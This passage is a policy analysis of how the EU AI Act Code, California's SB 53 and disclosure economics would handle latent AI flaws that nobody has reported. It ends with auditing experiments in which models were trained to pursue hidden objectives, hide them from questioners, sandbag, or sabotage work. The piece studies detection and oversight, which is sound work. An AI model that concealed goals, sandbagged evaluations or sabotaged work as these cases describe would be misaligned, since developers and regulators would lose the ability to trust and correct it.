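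In case 4, nobody notices the falsified log, so no deadline starts. A signatory that monitors its models and keeps records is somewhat more likely to notice later, but the Code's post-market monitoring begins only when a model goes on the market, and this one is still in internal use. In case 5, no test has found the concealed goal, so there is neither an incident nor a suspicion of one.

The EU's incident duty therefore reaches fewer latent flaws than California's. Its stronger provisions are the ones about risk assessment.

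### Model Reports

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory to the AI Office's Code must assess the model's systemic risks and send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. The assessment must cover four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The Code lists deception and misalignment with human intent among the causes of loss of control, so the assessment must cover them too.

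The Code also sets minimum standards for the testing. Signatories must examine a model's propensities (what it tends to do) as well as its capabilities, and must include open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. They must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, and the Code gives sandbagging as an example. One technique the Code suggests is fine-tuning, the further training that exposed the withheld knowledge in case 2.

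The Model Report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks and explain how the company elicited the model's capabilities. It must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company must also supply any transcript that materially changes how a risk should be understood. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless a national security law requires them.

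A developer that released the model in case 2 would therefore have to report the result that revealed the dangerous knowledge. In case 1, the developer should also report the concealed goal and explain why it considered the remaining risk acceptable. It could still argue that the goal was irrelevant to systemic risk, which is fairly plausible for a coding assistant that writes whatever scores well. The argument would be much weaker for a model that aimed to avoid retraining, because the Code lists resistance to goal modification as a source of risk.

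The duty to update the report matters most for flaws that surface after release. A signatory must update it on "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. Examples include near misses and anything suggesting that the original assessment was materially inaccurate. Because evidence triggers this duty, the developer in case 2 would have to revise its report if it had released the model based on the false score and found the hidden knowledge six months later, even if no one had misused the model.

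The timing is loose, since the company need only complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time" and give the AI Office access within five business days of confirming it internally. For its most capable models, it must also provide an updated report at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities and propensities have not changed. A flaw present since training is not a change, so the update rule helps only if the company recognises the flaw as new evidence.

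A larger gap is that the Model Report is due only when a company releases a model. A developer that finds a concealed goal and then shelves the model, or uses it only internally, does not have to file one. The public sees even less, because signatories publish a summary only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

The Code does require qualified independent evaluators to test a model before release, unless the company can't find any after a proper search or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. After release, evaluators must get free access to the most capable version, to its chain of thought where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. A signatory normally can't block them from publishing their findings for more than 30 business days. An outside group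 could therefore find a hidden objective and announce it even if it had caused no incident.

A model with a latent flaw can still qualify for the "similarly safe" exemption. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from immaterial differences, and the company must know of no difference in propensities that would materially increase the risk. A concealed goal would not disqualify the model under the second condition if nobody had found it. A model that sandbagged on the benchmarks would also look safer than it was, and could therefore be exempted from the outside evaluation most likely to catch the sandbagging.

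### What the Commission can ask for and test

Under Article 91, the Commission can also take the initiative and request documents and any further information needed to show that a provider complies with the Act, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92.

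An information request could reveal the concealed goal in case 1 if the developer had judged it irrelevant and left it out of the Model Report. The AI Office would have to make a broad enough request, such as one for the results of every audit that searched for hidden objectives. A similar request could reveal the two conflicting test scores in case 2. In case 4 it might turn up the altered log, but the AI Office would have no particular reason to think the log was false.

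Requesting documents cannot help with case 5, because the company has no document about the goal. An evaluation by the Commission could in principle, since its experts would test the model directly instead of relying on the company's account of it. They would need access to the model and methods that worked where the developer's had failed. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the Commission still had no hands-on access to frontier models and depended on companies to volunteer it. The Commission's enforcement powers began that August, but The New Indian Express later reported that the EU had waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of American export control orders, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again. The AI Office employs about 125 people for all its work on the Act.

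Employees can also alert the Commission to illegal conduct through a confidential tool, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Leaving a relevant test result out of a Model Report might well count as illegal conduct, but a model having a concealed goal would not.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate providers of general-purpose models, order corrective measures and impose fines. It sent its first information requests later that month. Mondaq dates them to August 29 and describes such requests as legally binding. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24 and reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". At least for AI systems, a provider does not have to answer a simple request, and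 a formal decision carries more force. It is therefore uncertain how binding the first requests were.

One set of requests covered model security, independent evaluations, and monitoring after release. Those topics overlap with the Code's provisions on latent flaws, though the Commission has not published the questions. Another set, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and summaries of training data.

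In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the hacking incidents because it found what they had volunteered insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews. Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before going public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission had not found any breach of the Act at that point.

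OpenAI did not file a formal report on a later security incident known as "RubyGems". A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv, adding that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

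## Studies of breach notification laws

American states adopted breach notification laws at different times between 2003 and 2018, which lets researchers compare states that had a law with states that didn't yet. Most of these comparisons examine identity theft, the harm that worried California's legislature, and their results differ on whether the laws reduce it. They do not count flaws that nobody exploited, but some test whether companies find and fix their flaws to avoid having to send a notice.

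### The 6% estimate

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, estimated that adopting a disclosure law reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%. They used complaints that victims made to the US Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009. A pre-publication version describes the method in detail and gives an estimate of 5.7%.

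The authors added up each state's complaints for every six-month period, which gave them 800 observations. By the end of 2009, 45 states had a law, but only California had one before 2005. Their model was roughly:

log(identity theft) = β × law + state effect + period effect + controls + error

"Law" is 1 if the state had a breach notification law in that period and 0 if it did not. The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the period effect accounts for national trends. The controls include income, unemployment, population, other kinds of fraud, and laws that let consumers freeze or check their credit reports. The coefficient β is roughly the proportional change in identity theft once a state has a law. The estimate is −0.057, a fall of about 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 9.8%.

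This comparison would mislead if states had passed their laws because identity theft was already rising unusually fast. The study found that states with more identity theft did not adopt laws earlier or faster than others. Luck seems to have played a large part in the timing. Joe Simitian, who co-introduced California's law, attributed its passage partly to a spelling error and a news story on page three.

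The estimate is rather fragile, though. When the authors measured identity theft per 100,000 people instead of on a log scale, the fall was about 4% and only marginally significant. Stricter laws did no better than weaker ones. Identity theft was about 3% lower a year after adoption, but the authors found no significant effect at six months or at 18 months and beyond. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2008) had presented an earlier version of the study at a workshop, and at that point they had found no statistically significant effect, according to iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?*

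It is also unclear what the 6% is a percentage of. The paper describes it as a fall in identity theft caused by breaches, but the FTC complaints cover identity theft of every kind, including theft that began with a stolen wallet. The paper argues that a breach law has no effect on wallet theft, so any change the law produces must come from breaches. That is reasonable, but it makes the estimate a share of all reported identity theft. If breaches cause 35% of identity theft, the highest share the paper cites, breach-related theft would have had to fall by about a sixth to produce a 6% fall overall.

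That would be a large effect for letters that many people ignore. One survey cited in the study found that 44% of identity theft victims had ignored breach notices. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people offered free credit monitoring took it. Better security at companies might account for the rest of the effect, but this study cannot separate that from the effect of the letters.

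Even when a flaw hurts someone, the victim often can't trace the harm back to it. In an FTC telephone survey, 56% of identity theft victims didn't know how the thief got their information. A study of identity theft can detect unexploited flaws only indirectly, if companies fix enough of them to reduce later theft.

### Later studies of identity theft

The laws' effect on identity theft may have faded. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) also found a significant fall in identity theft between 2005 and 2010, but no significant change from 2005 to 2019.

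There are at least two plausible explanations. Romanosky and colleagues raise the possibility that people stopped reading the notices as more arrived. Or the laws may have kept working in a way that comparisons between states can't detect. A national company that improves its security because of California's law also protects its customers in Alabama, so little changes when Alabama passes its own law. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, suggests this as a reason late adopters may have benefited less.

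Kesari used FTC data from 2000 to 2020 and the synthetic control method. He compared each state that adopted a law with a weighted average of states without one, choosing the weights so that the two had similar rates of identity theft before the law. The estimated effect is the difference between their rates afterwards. He applied the same method to individual legal provisions, which states added at different times.

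| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify consumers | −5.6% |
| Notice to a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed deadline for notice | −9.3% |
| Consumers' right to sue | −3.4% |
| Notice required when encrypted data is stolen along with its key | −11.5% |
| No exemption for breaches the company considers low-risk | +4.9% |

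The first estimate is close to the original 6%, but Kesari doesn't rely on it. He later writes that there is "little evidence" that the basic duty affected identity theft, and reported theft rose in some states that adopted it, including Texas and Florida. The estimate for deadlines is the least reliable in the table, because the artificial states matched the real ones much less closely before adoption than they did for the other provisions. That makes it a poor basis for predicting the effect of California's new 30-day limit.

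The Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) also compared provisions, using ordinary regression on data up to 2015. In both this analysis and Kesari's, provisions on regulators, credit agencies and lawsuits were associated with less identity theft. The two analyses had opposite results on deadlines, encryption and exemptions for low-risk breaches, which Kesari attributes to their different periods and methods. These results therefore offer little guidance on how high to set a reporting threshold, one of the main disputes over AI incident laws.

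The agreement on regulators is more useful, since SB 53 and the EU AI Act both send reports to public authorities. Kesari suggests that regulators and credit agencies have more expertise and resources than the average consumer, though he can't establish exactly how telling them reduces identity theft. A regulator could also use a report about a model's concealed goal, which would mean little to most of the model's users. But in these studies, companies told regulators about breaches they had already found, so the results don't show whether regulators would have found anything on their own.

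### Whether companies fix their flaws

In theory, a notification law makes companies improve their security because they fear losing their reputation and customers if they have to announce a breach. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024), a study of demand at the retailer Home Depot after a large breach, treats this as the main way the laws should work. If the theory is right, the laws would also lead companies to find and repair flaws that nobody has exploited, without outsiders learning of them.

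Breach counts are a poor test of whether a notification law makes breaches rarer. Romanosky and colleagues point out that many breaches enter the statistics only because a law forces companies to disclose them, so breaches can appear to increase just when the law starts to work. For this reason, they studied identity theft instead. AI incident reports would be similarly hard to interpret. A rise after SB 53 took effect could mean that models were behaving worse, that developers were looking harder for problems, or only that developers had started to report them.

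Vaaler and Greenwood compared states year by year from 2005 to 2019, using a database of more than 9,000 breaches kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a Californian non-profit. They found no significant change in the number of breaches or records exposed after notification laws took effect. This was true of both outside hacks and employees' mistakes, and of laws that let consumers sue. The result also held when they left out breaches that the database had obtained from state attorneys general, some of whom had begun publishing reports during the period.

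They describe these results as precisely estimated nulls, meaning that the laws had close to no effect, rather than an effect too uncertain to detect. Their figures don't support so strong a claim. For the number of breaches, the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 24% to a rise of about 21%. That range easily includes a 6% fall, which would be comparable to the early estimate for identity theft. They also set a generous threshold for a negligible effect, counting anything smaller than 36% of a standard deviation. By that standard, a law could cut the number of exposed records, which they measured on a log scale, by 80% and its effect would still count as negligible.

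The reporting problem may also have hidden a real improvement. If a law prevented some breaches and made companies disclose more of the rest, the number of reported breaches might barely change. Vaaler and Greenwood think it highly unlikely that the two effects would cancel out. But they also describe earlier work by Bernold Nieuwesteeg, who used the same database up to 2012 and found that the laws increased the number of notifications. Researchers who followed individual companies, rather than state totals, have reported a significant fall in breaches. This evidence leaves it uncertain whether the laws prevent breaches, and there is no good reason to think they prevent most of them.

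One reason may be that a breach often costs a company less than the theory assumes. Romanosky and colleagues cite research that found share prices fell 0.6% on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach, and soon recovered. The retailer TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million from a breach that exposed more than 47 million customer records, but a year later its quarterly profit was up 47%.

Another possible reason is that the duty often falls on the wrong company. Legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, whose work Kesari discusses, argue that data security law focuses on organisations that suffer breaches instead of those that write vulnerable software. AI incident laws partly avoid this problem, because a frontier developer has to report on a model that it made and can change.

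Encryption is the clearest example of how a notification law can encourage companies to fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. Most state laws excuse a company from giving notice if the stolen data was encrypted and the thief cannot decrypt it. California's legislators said they meant this to encourage encryption. A company that stores Social Security numbers unencrypted therefore has a reason to encrypt them, even if no one has ever stolen its data.

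SB 53 could have a similar effect. A developer that wants to avoid reporting a falsified log might search its model for hidden objectives before deploying it, and retrain it if it found one. The model might be safer as a result, though there would be no report. But a developer can't be nearly as sure that retraining has removed an objective as a company can be that its files are encrypted. The duty to report could also discourage developers from searching, since a developer that doesn't search has less to report. Economists have worked out this argument formally.

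### Breaches found late

A company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed, and some breaches go unnoticed for a long time. Hackers attacked Yahoo in 2013. In October 2017, the New York Times reported that they had compromised all three billion of its accounts. Kesari cites the case among the largest on record. Under California's law, Yahoo had no duty to notify a user until it knew, or reasonably believed, that the hackers had taken that user's data. Kesari also cites reporting that the attack on the software company SolarWinds left American government agencies vulnerable for nine months.

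Security companies publish figures on how long intruders typically go undetected. These figures cover only breaches that somebody eventually detected, so they probably make detection look faster than it is, and they can't show what share of all breaches is ever detected.

This limitation is worse for latent alignment flaws. The Yahoo attack at least had a date, and investigators could later work out what the hackers had accessed. The falsified log in case 4 is comparable, since someone might still find the discrepancy. But a study based on past incidents would leave out the undiscovered goal in case 5, however carefully the researchers collected their data.

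### Breaches that companies keep quiet

Some companies find a breach and don't report it. In *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip*, Bisogni, Asghari and Van Eeten treat the notifications that reach the public as the visible part of a larger total. Researchers can't count the breaches that companies hide.

*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) partly gets around this problem by comparing cyberattacks that listed companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld but outsiders later discovered. Listed companies are supposed to tell investors about attacks serious enough to matter to them. A company's share value fell by about 3.6% in the month a withheld attack came out, compared with about 0.7% for disclosed attacks.

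The natural interpretation is that companies disclose minor attacks and hide serious ones. If so, the publicly known attacks make attacks overall look milder than they are. But investors may have been punishing the concealment as well as the attack, since a company that hides one problem might be hiding others. Under either explanation, the companies evidently had bad news that they hadn't shared.

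The study's "withheld" group also includes only attacks that someone outside the company found out about, so it leaves out any that stayed secret. An outsider would probably need a leak to learn of the concealed goal in case 1, so the study can't be used to estimate how often AI developers withhold such audit results.

Most states also let a company skip the notice if it investigates a breach and concludes that harm to consumers is unlikely. Kesari describes the standards companies use to decide this as somewhat opaque and subjective, and consumer advocates have criticised them. In New Jersey, a company that decides misuse is not reasonably possible must put that in writing and keep the document for five years, which makes the decision easier to check later. SB 53 has no equivalent requirement for a developer that examines a model's deception and decides it falls short of a critical safety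 incident.

Managers seem to handle bad news differently depending on how much discretion the law gives them. A later study by Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) examined whether managers traded their own company's shares while they knew about a cyberattack that the public did not. Managers were less likely to do so when state law clearly required them to report the attack than when disclosure depended more on their own discretion. SB 53's deception clause also leaves a good deal to discretion, because the developer judges the increase in risk before anyone outside the company knows there is something to assess.

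## Economic models of disclosure duties

A developer reports a latent alignment flaw only if it finds the flaw, the law requires a report on what it found, and it obeys the law. The chance of all three is a product:

R = d × t × c

Here d is the chance that the developer's testing finds the flaw, t is the chance that the finding meets the reporting trigger, and c is the chance that the developer then complies. The numbers below are illustrative.

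| Reporting rule | d | t | c | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm trigger | 0.30 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Harm trigger plus a narrow deception clause | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.4% |
| Evidence trigger | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 16.8% |
| Evidence trigger, after developers cut testing | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 5.6% |

A latent flaw has caused no visible harm, so t is zero under a pure harm trigger, and better testing produces no extra reports. The second row roughly resembles SB 53. The evidence trigger has a lower c because a company can hide an audit result more easily than an injury.

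The last row of the table allows for the economists' main objection, that a duty to report can discourage searching and so lower d. Even after developers cut their testing by two-thirds, the evidence trigger still yields about four times as many reports as the narrow clause. But developers then know of about 10% of the flaws instead of 30%, and they can't repair the rest, so a rule could produce more reports and less safe models.

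### The incentive not to look

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, described a paradox in their model, where sellers test their products and disclose the results unless the law makes disclosure mandatory. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings. Some laws leave open the option of not testing. The US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Lead-Based Paint Disclosure Rule (Section 1018 of Title X)* describes a duty to disclose "known information" about lead paint before selling or renting out most older homes, so an owner who has never tested the paint may have nothing to disclose.

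*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives the fullest treatment of disclosure duties. In its model, each firm makes a different product and doesn't initially know how harmful it is. A firm can pay to find out, at a cost that varies between firms, and can then prove the result to buyers. Buyers know how harm varies across products, but they can't tell whether a firm has a result, or what it is, unless the firm discloses it. They draw rational conclusions when a firm stays silent. If the law requires disclosure, the state can discover, at least some of the time, whether a firm has information. In the basic version, firms aren't liable for the harm their products cause.

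One of their examples shows how a disclosure duty can stop firms from testing. Suppose 90% of buyers value a product at 5 and the other 10% value it at 7. The product costs nothing to make. The buyer bears its expected harm, which is 4 with a probability of 25% and 6 with a probability of 75%. Testing costs half of the firms 0.2 and the other half 1.

Under a disclosure duty, buyers expect 5.5 in harm from an untested product. Only those who value it at 7 buy it, at a price of 1.5, for a profit of 0.15 per potential buyer. A firm that tests and gets a good result can sell to everyone at a price of 1, for a profit of 1. After a bad result it can sell only to the top tenth of buyers, for a profit of 0.1. Before the cost of the test, a firm that tests therefore earns 0.325 on average, 0.175 more than one that doesn't. The cheapest test costs 0.2, so no firm tests.

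Without the duty, a firm can hide a bad result. Buyers therefore raise their estimate of the harm from a product with no published result to 5.71, which cuts the profit from publishing nothing to 0.129. A firm that tests earns 1 a quarter of the time and 0.129 otherwise, so testing is worth 0.218 and half the firms do it. Testing is more attractive than under the duty because firms can conceal bad results and because buyers are more suspicious of firms that publish nothing. Overall welfare, meaning buyers' benefits minus harm and costs, is 0.163 without the duty and 0.15 with it.

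That gain comes entirely from more people buying the safer products once firms have shown that they are safe. Firms with bad results keep quiet. Neither rule reveals any harmful products in this example, so it shows that a disclosure duty can defeat its own purpose, but not that voluntary disclosure would surface flaws.

The result also depends on the numbers. When Polinsky and Shavell raise the probability of a good result to 80%, testing is worth 0.22 even under the duty. The same firms test under both rules, and welfare is higher with the duty, at 0.79 against 0.70. In the earlier example, the duty deters testing only because the cheaper test costs between 0.175 and 0.218. Those firms would test under either rule if it cost 0.1, and under neither if it cost 0.3.

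*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that society does better when sellers have to disclose. But *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2020) shows that mandatory disclosure loses its advantage when owners, even before investigating, know more about their assets than buyers do. AI developers are probably in that position, since they often have some idea of where a model's training might have gone wrong.

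### What buyers can infer from silence

If buyers treat silence as a sign of low quality, a disclosure duty might be unnecessary. Golding (1982) works through the argument in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, a staff paper for the Federal Trade Commission. Suppose product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and every firm knows its own. If all firms are silent, buyers assume a quality of 0.5, so firms above 0.5 reveal theirs. Buyers then assume that the remaining firms average 0.25, so those above 0.25 reveal theirs too. This continues until only the worst firm is silent, and buyers can infer its quality from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

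Unravelling stops early if some firms don't know their quality. In Golding's next model, a test gives no answer with probability p. A firm with a bad result can then pretend to have none, or claim that it never ran the test. In equilibrium, firms reveal their quality only if it is above a cutoff of √p / (1 + √p). If a quarter of firms are uninformed, the cutoff is one-third, so a third of the informed firms hide their results. Half of the silent firms are then hiding bad news, but buyers can't tell which ones. Even if only 1% of firms are uninformed, about 9% of the rest can hide their results.

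A customer who sees no published alignment audit likewise can't tell whether the developer found a hidden objective and said nothing or never looked. Polinsky and Shavell observe that honest firms would like to prove they have no information, but assume that a private auditor can't certify this. The state is better placed to find out because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath.

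According to Dranove and Jin, unravelling also requires buyers to know how quality varies across the market and to judge it on a single, well-defined scale. Neither condition is close to holding for hidden objectives, since nobody knows how common they are. Real people may also be less suspicious than the theory assumes. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people with private information revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many recipients were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Customers are unlikely to get much feedback about a concealed goal. Investors can make a similar mistake. The model in *The Dog that Did Not Bark* implies that a company is under less pressure to disclose when share prices don't fully reflect its silence.

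AI companies can also publish selectively instead of staying silent. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) warns that sellers can highlight favourable benchmarks while under-reporting safety risks. A long document full of good results may make a missing audit harder to notice.

### Keeping developers testing

In the example where the duty stopped all testing, the cheaper test cost only 0.025 more than it was worth to the firm, so a modest extra incentive would have made it worth running.

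The most direct remedy is to require the testing as well. Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly regulate how firms acquire information, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this. In one of their examples, US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. A developer could similarly pass a prescribed audit that looks for the wrong kind of hidden objective.

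A testing duty can still produce information that wouldn't otherwise exist. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) proposes that designers of automated decision systems in socially important fields should have to calculate and provide an error profile, a breakdown of the mistakes their systems make. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) argues that sellers who choose their own tests tend to choose simple pass/fail certificates, and that a regulator could improve matters by raising the standard for certification. But stricter tests have costs, and Golding found that mandatory testing could raise or lower welfare, depending on whether the improvement in quality was worth the expense.

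Another option is to hold companies liable for what they should have known. A developer could then no longer defend itself by saying it never ran an audit. In the example, an expected penalty just over 0.025 for failing to test would change the firm's decision. A court would have to decide what a reasonable audit would have found, which is difficult while auditing methods are still experimental. Polinsky and Shavell don't model this kind of liability. Their negligence rule concerns care in making the product, and their main result still holds under it.

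Strict liability, which makes a firm pay for harm however careful it was, does change their result. Buyers who expect full compensation needn't worry about the risk, so hiding it gains the firm nothing and the two disclosure rules become equivalent. The firm also has a reason to learn about the risk, to set the right price. But this relies on the firm being able to pay. A developer might not be able to compensate the victims of the catastrophes that SB 53 describes, in which case it would pay for only part of the harm its ignorance caused.

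Raising the penalty for concealment can reduce disclosure. In *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, Dye (2017) models a seller who owes the buyer damages for withholding information, and finds that the seller discloses less often when the damages are larger or detection is more likely. A likely reason is that buyers will pay more despite the chance of an undisclosed risk if they expect compensation for it. SB 53's penalties probably wouldn't have this effect, because the attorney general, not customers, sues for them.

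Companies may also report more if reporting carries less legal risk. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours, which protect those who disclose from some legal consequences. They thought companies might otherwise have strong reasons to suppress information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends a related protection for researchers and auditors who test models in good faith. It would shield them from lawsuits and loss of access to the model, provided they disclose responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. Developers could offer much of this by contract without waiting for legislation. A safe harbour for developers needs similar limits, because a company that escaped all liability by reporting a flaw would have less reason to prevent or repair it.

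Finally, developers have their own reasons to test. Polinsky and Shavell treat a product's harm as fixed, so a test in their model can change only the product's price and who buys it. But an AI developer that finds a flaw can retrain the model. It would want to know if a coding assistant was writing code only to satisfy the grader, because customers would eventually notice. In the example, the cheaper test would be worthwhile despite the duty if the expected benefit from repairs exceeded 0.025.

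This incentive is weaker for flaws that don't bother customers. A model that hides its knowledge of pathogens can still be an excellent coding assistant, and the people it endangers may not be the developer's customers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) adds that customers generally know little about the harm an AI system might do, so market pressure alone may not make companies invest enough in safety.

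### False alarms and the trigger

More testing also means more false alarms, which can easily outnumber the real ones when the flaw is rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1% of models have a serious hidden objective, and that an audit flags 80% of them but also 5% of the models without one. Of 1,000 models, 10 have such an objective and the audit flags 8 of them. It also flags about 50 of the other 990, so roughly 86% of its alarms are false.

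In general, if b is the share of models with the flaw, s is the audit's detection rate and f is its false-alarm rate:

share of alarms that are false = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + sb]

With s kept at 80%, the results are:

| Share of models with the flaw | False alarms if f is 5% | False alarms if f is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 93% |
| 1% | 86% | 55% |
| 10% | 36% | 10% |

Catching more of the real flaws barely lowers the share of alarms that are false. If the audit in the 1% case caught all 10 flawed models, 83% of its alarms would still be false.

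Reporting can be worthwhile even when a developer is not nearly certain that a flaw is real. The alarm has raised the probability of a serious hidden objective from 1% to about 14%, and whether that justifies a report depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If an unreported flaw does harm M and a false report does harm F, a report is worthwhile when the probability of a real flaw exceeds F / (F + M). A confidential report to a regulator does fairly little harm. If missing a real flaw is 20 times as bad as sending a false report, the threshold is about 5%, so a single alarm is enough to justify a report.

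A mistaken public announcement does more harm, because it can damage a sound product and teach people to ignore later warnings. If a missed flaw is only twice as bad as a false announcement, the threshold rises to 33%. The developer would then need more evidence, such as a second audit. If that audit is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first, about 72% of the models that fail both will have a real hidden objective. But only 64% of flawed models would fail both audits, and the errors may well not be independent, because a model that deceives one team of auditors might deceive the next in the same way.

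These calculations favour a low trigger for confidential reports and a higher one for public notice. Confidential reporting, even with a low trigger, would also deter testing less than a duty to publish every alarm would. The reports would not necessarily overwhelm the regulator. If developers audited 20 frontier models a year, the illustrative rates would produce about one alarm a year, most likely a false one.

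The notification trigger would have to be an audit's conclusion, not each test within it. An audit of 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would raise at least one false alarm for 64% of sound models. The deadline should still run from the first alarm, to prevent the open-ended delay that SB 53's discovery rule may allow.

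## Experiments in finding hidden goals and withheld knowledge

An evidence trigger produces reports only if developers can find the evidence. Researchers test this with auditing games, in which one group deliberately trains a flaw into a model and another group looks for it without knowing what it is. The success rate gives a rough estimate of d, the chance that a developer's testing finds a flaw. Results have ranged from all three teams succeeding to success rates below 50%, depending on the kind of flaw and what the auditors could do with the model.

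### Four teams and a planted goal

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers taught the model that reward models have 52 biases, all invented, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. The model would then add chocolate where it didn't belong to raise its score. The researchers also trained it to hide the objective from anyone who asked. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the project, said it took several months.

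Three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages through an API and failed despite extensive efforts. Because only one team had such limited access, it's hard to separate the effect of access from the team's skill.

VentureBeat describes two of the researchers' methods. The model had been trained to conceal its objective when writing as the assistant, so the researchers had it write the user's next message instead, and it sometimes stated the objective outright. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to label. Some features connected with the objective were active even when the request was innocuous.

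Marks told VentureBeat that it was still a little early to require such audits, though he thought the industry should consider making them standard practice that year.

### Automated auditors

A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that can play the same game repeatedly, using chat, data analysis and tools for examining the model's internals. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early guesses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Success depended mainly on searching the training data and examining the internals. The researchers had developed the agent on the same game they used to test it, so these figures may somewhat overstate its ability.

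*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated auditor on many more flaws. The 14 hidden behaviours included flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Combining two ways of instilling each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to admit it produced 56 models. The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

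| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text for the model to continue, drafted by a second AI model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with prompts drafted by a second AI model | 53.2% |
| Opening words for the model's answers, drafted by a second AI model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
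| Adjusting the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

The last two tools made the agent slightly or substantially worse. Models adjusted toward honesty often claimed faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued these false leads. The agent also had trouble interpreting good evidence. One hidden behaviour was to write code that recognises the test cases for an impossible problem and returns the expected answers. This is much like the coding assistant that writes whatever its grader rewards. A sparse autoencoder correctly pointed to competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour.

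The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% of attempts on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. On that group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer looking for a real flaw doesn't know which group its model resembles.

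These rates probably overstate how often an audit would produce a finding fit to report. A developer with ten guesses still has to work out which one is right, if any. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark also can't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a sound model.

Anthropic has also tested a version of the audit that it runs on its own models before release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two benign versions. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts. A researcher given two hours to review the results classified all five models correctly.

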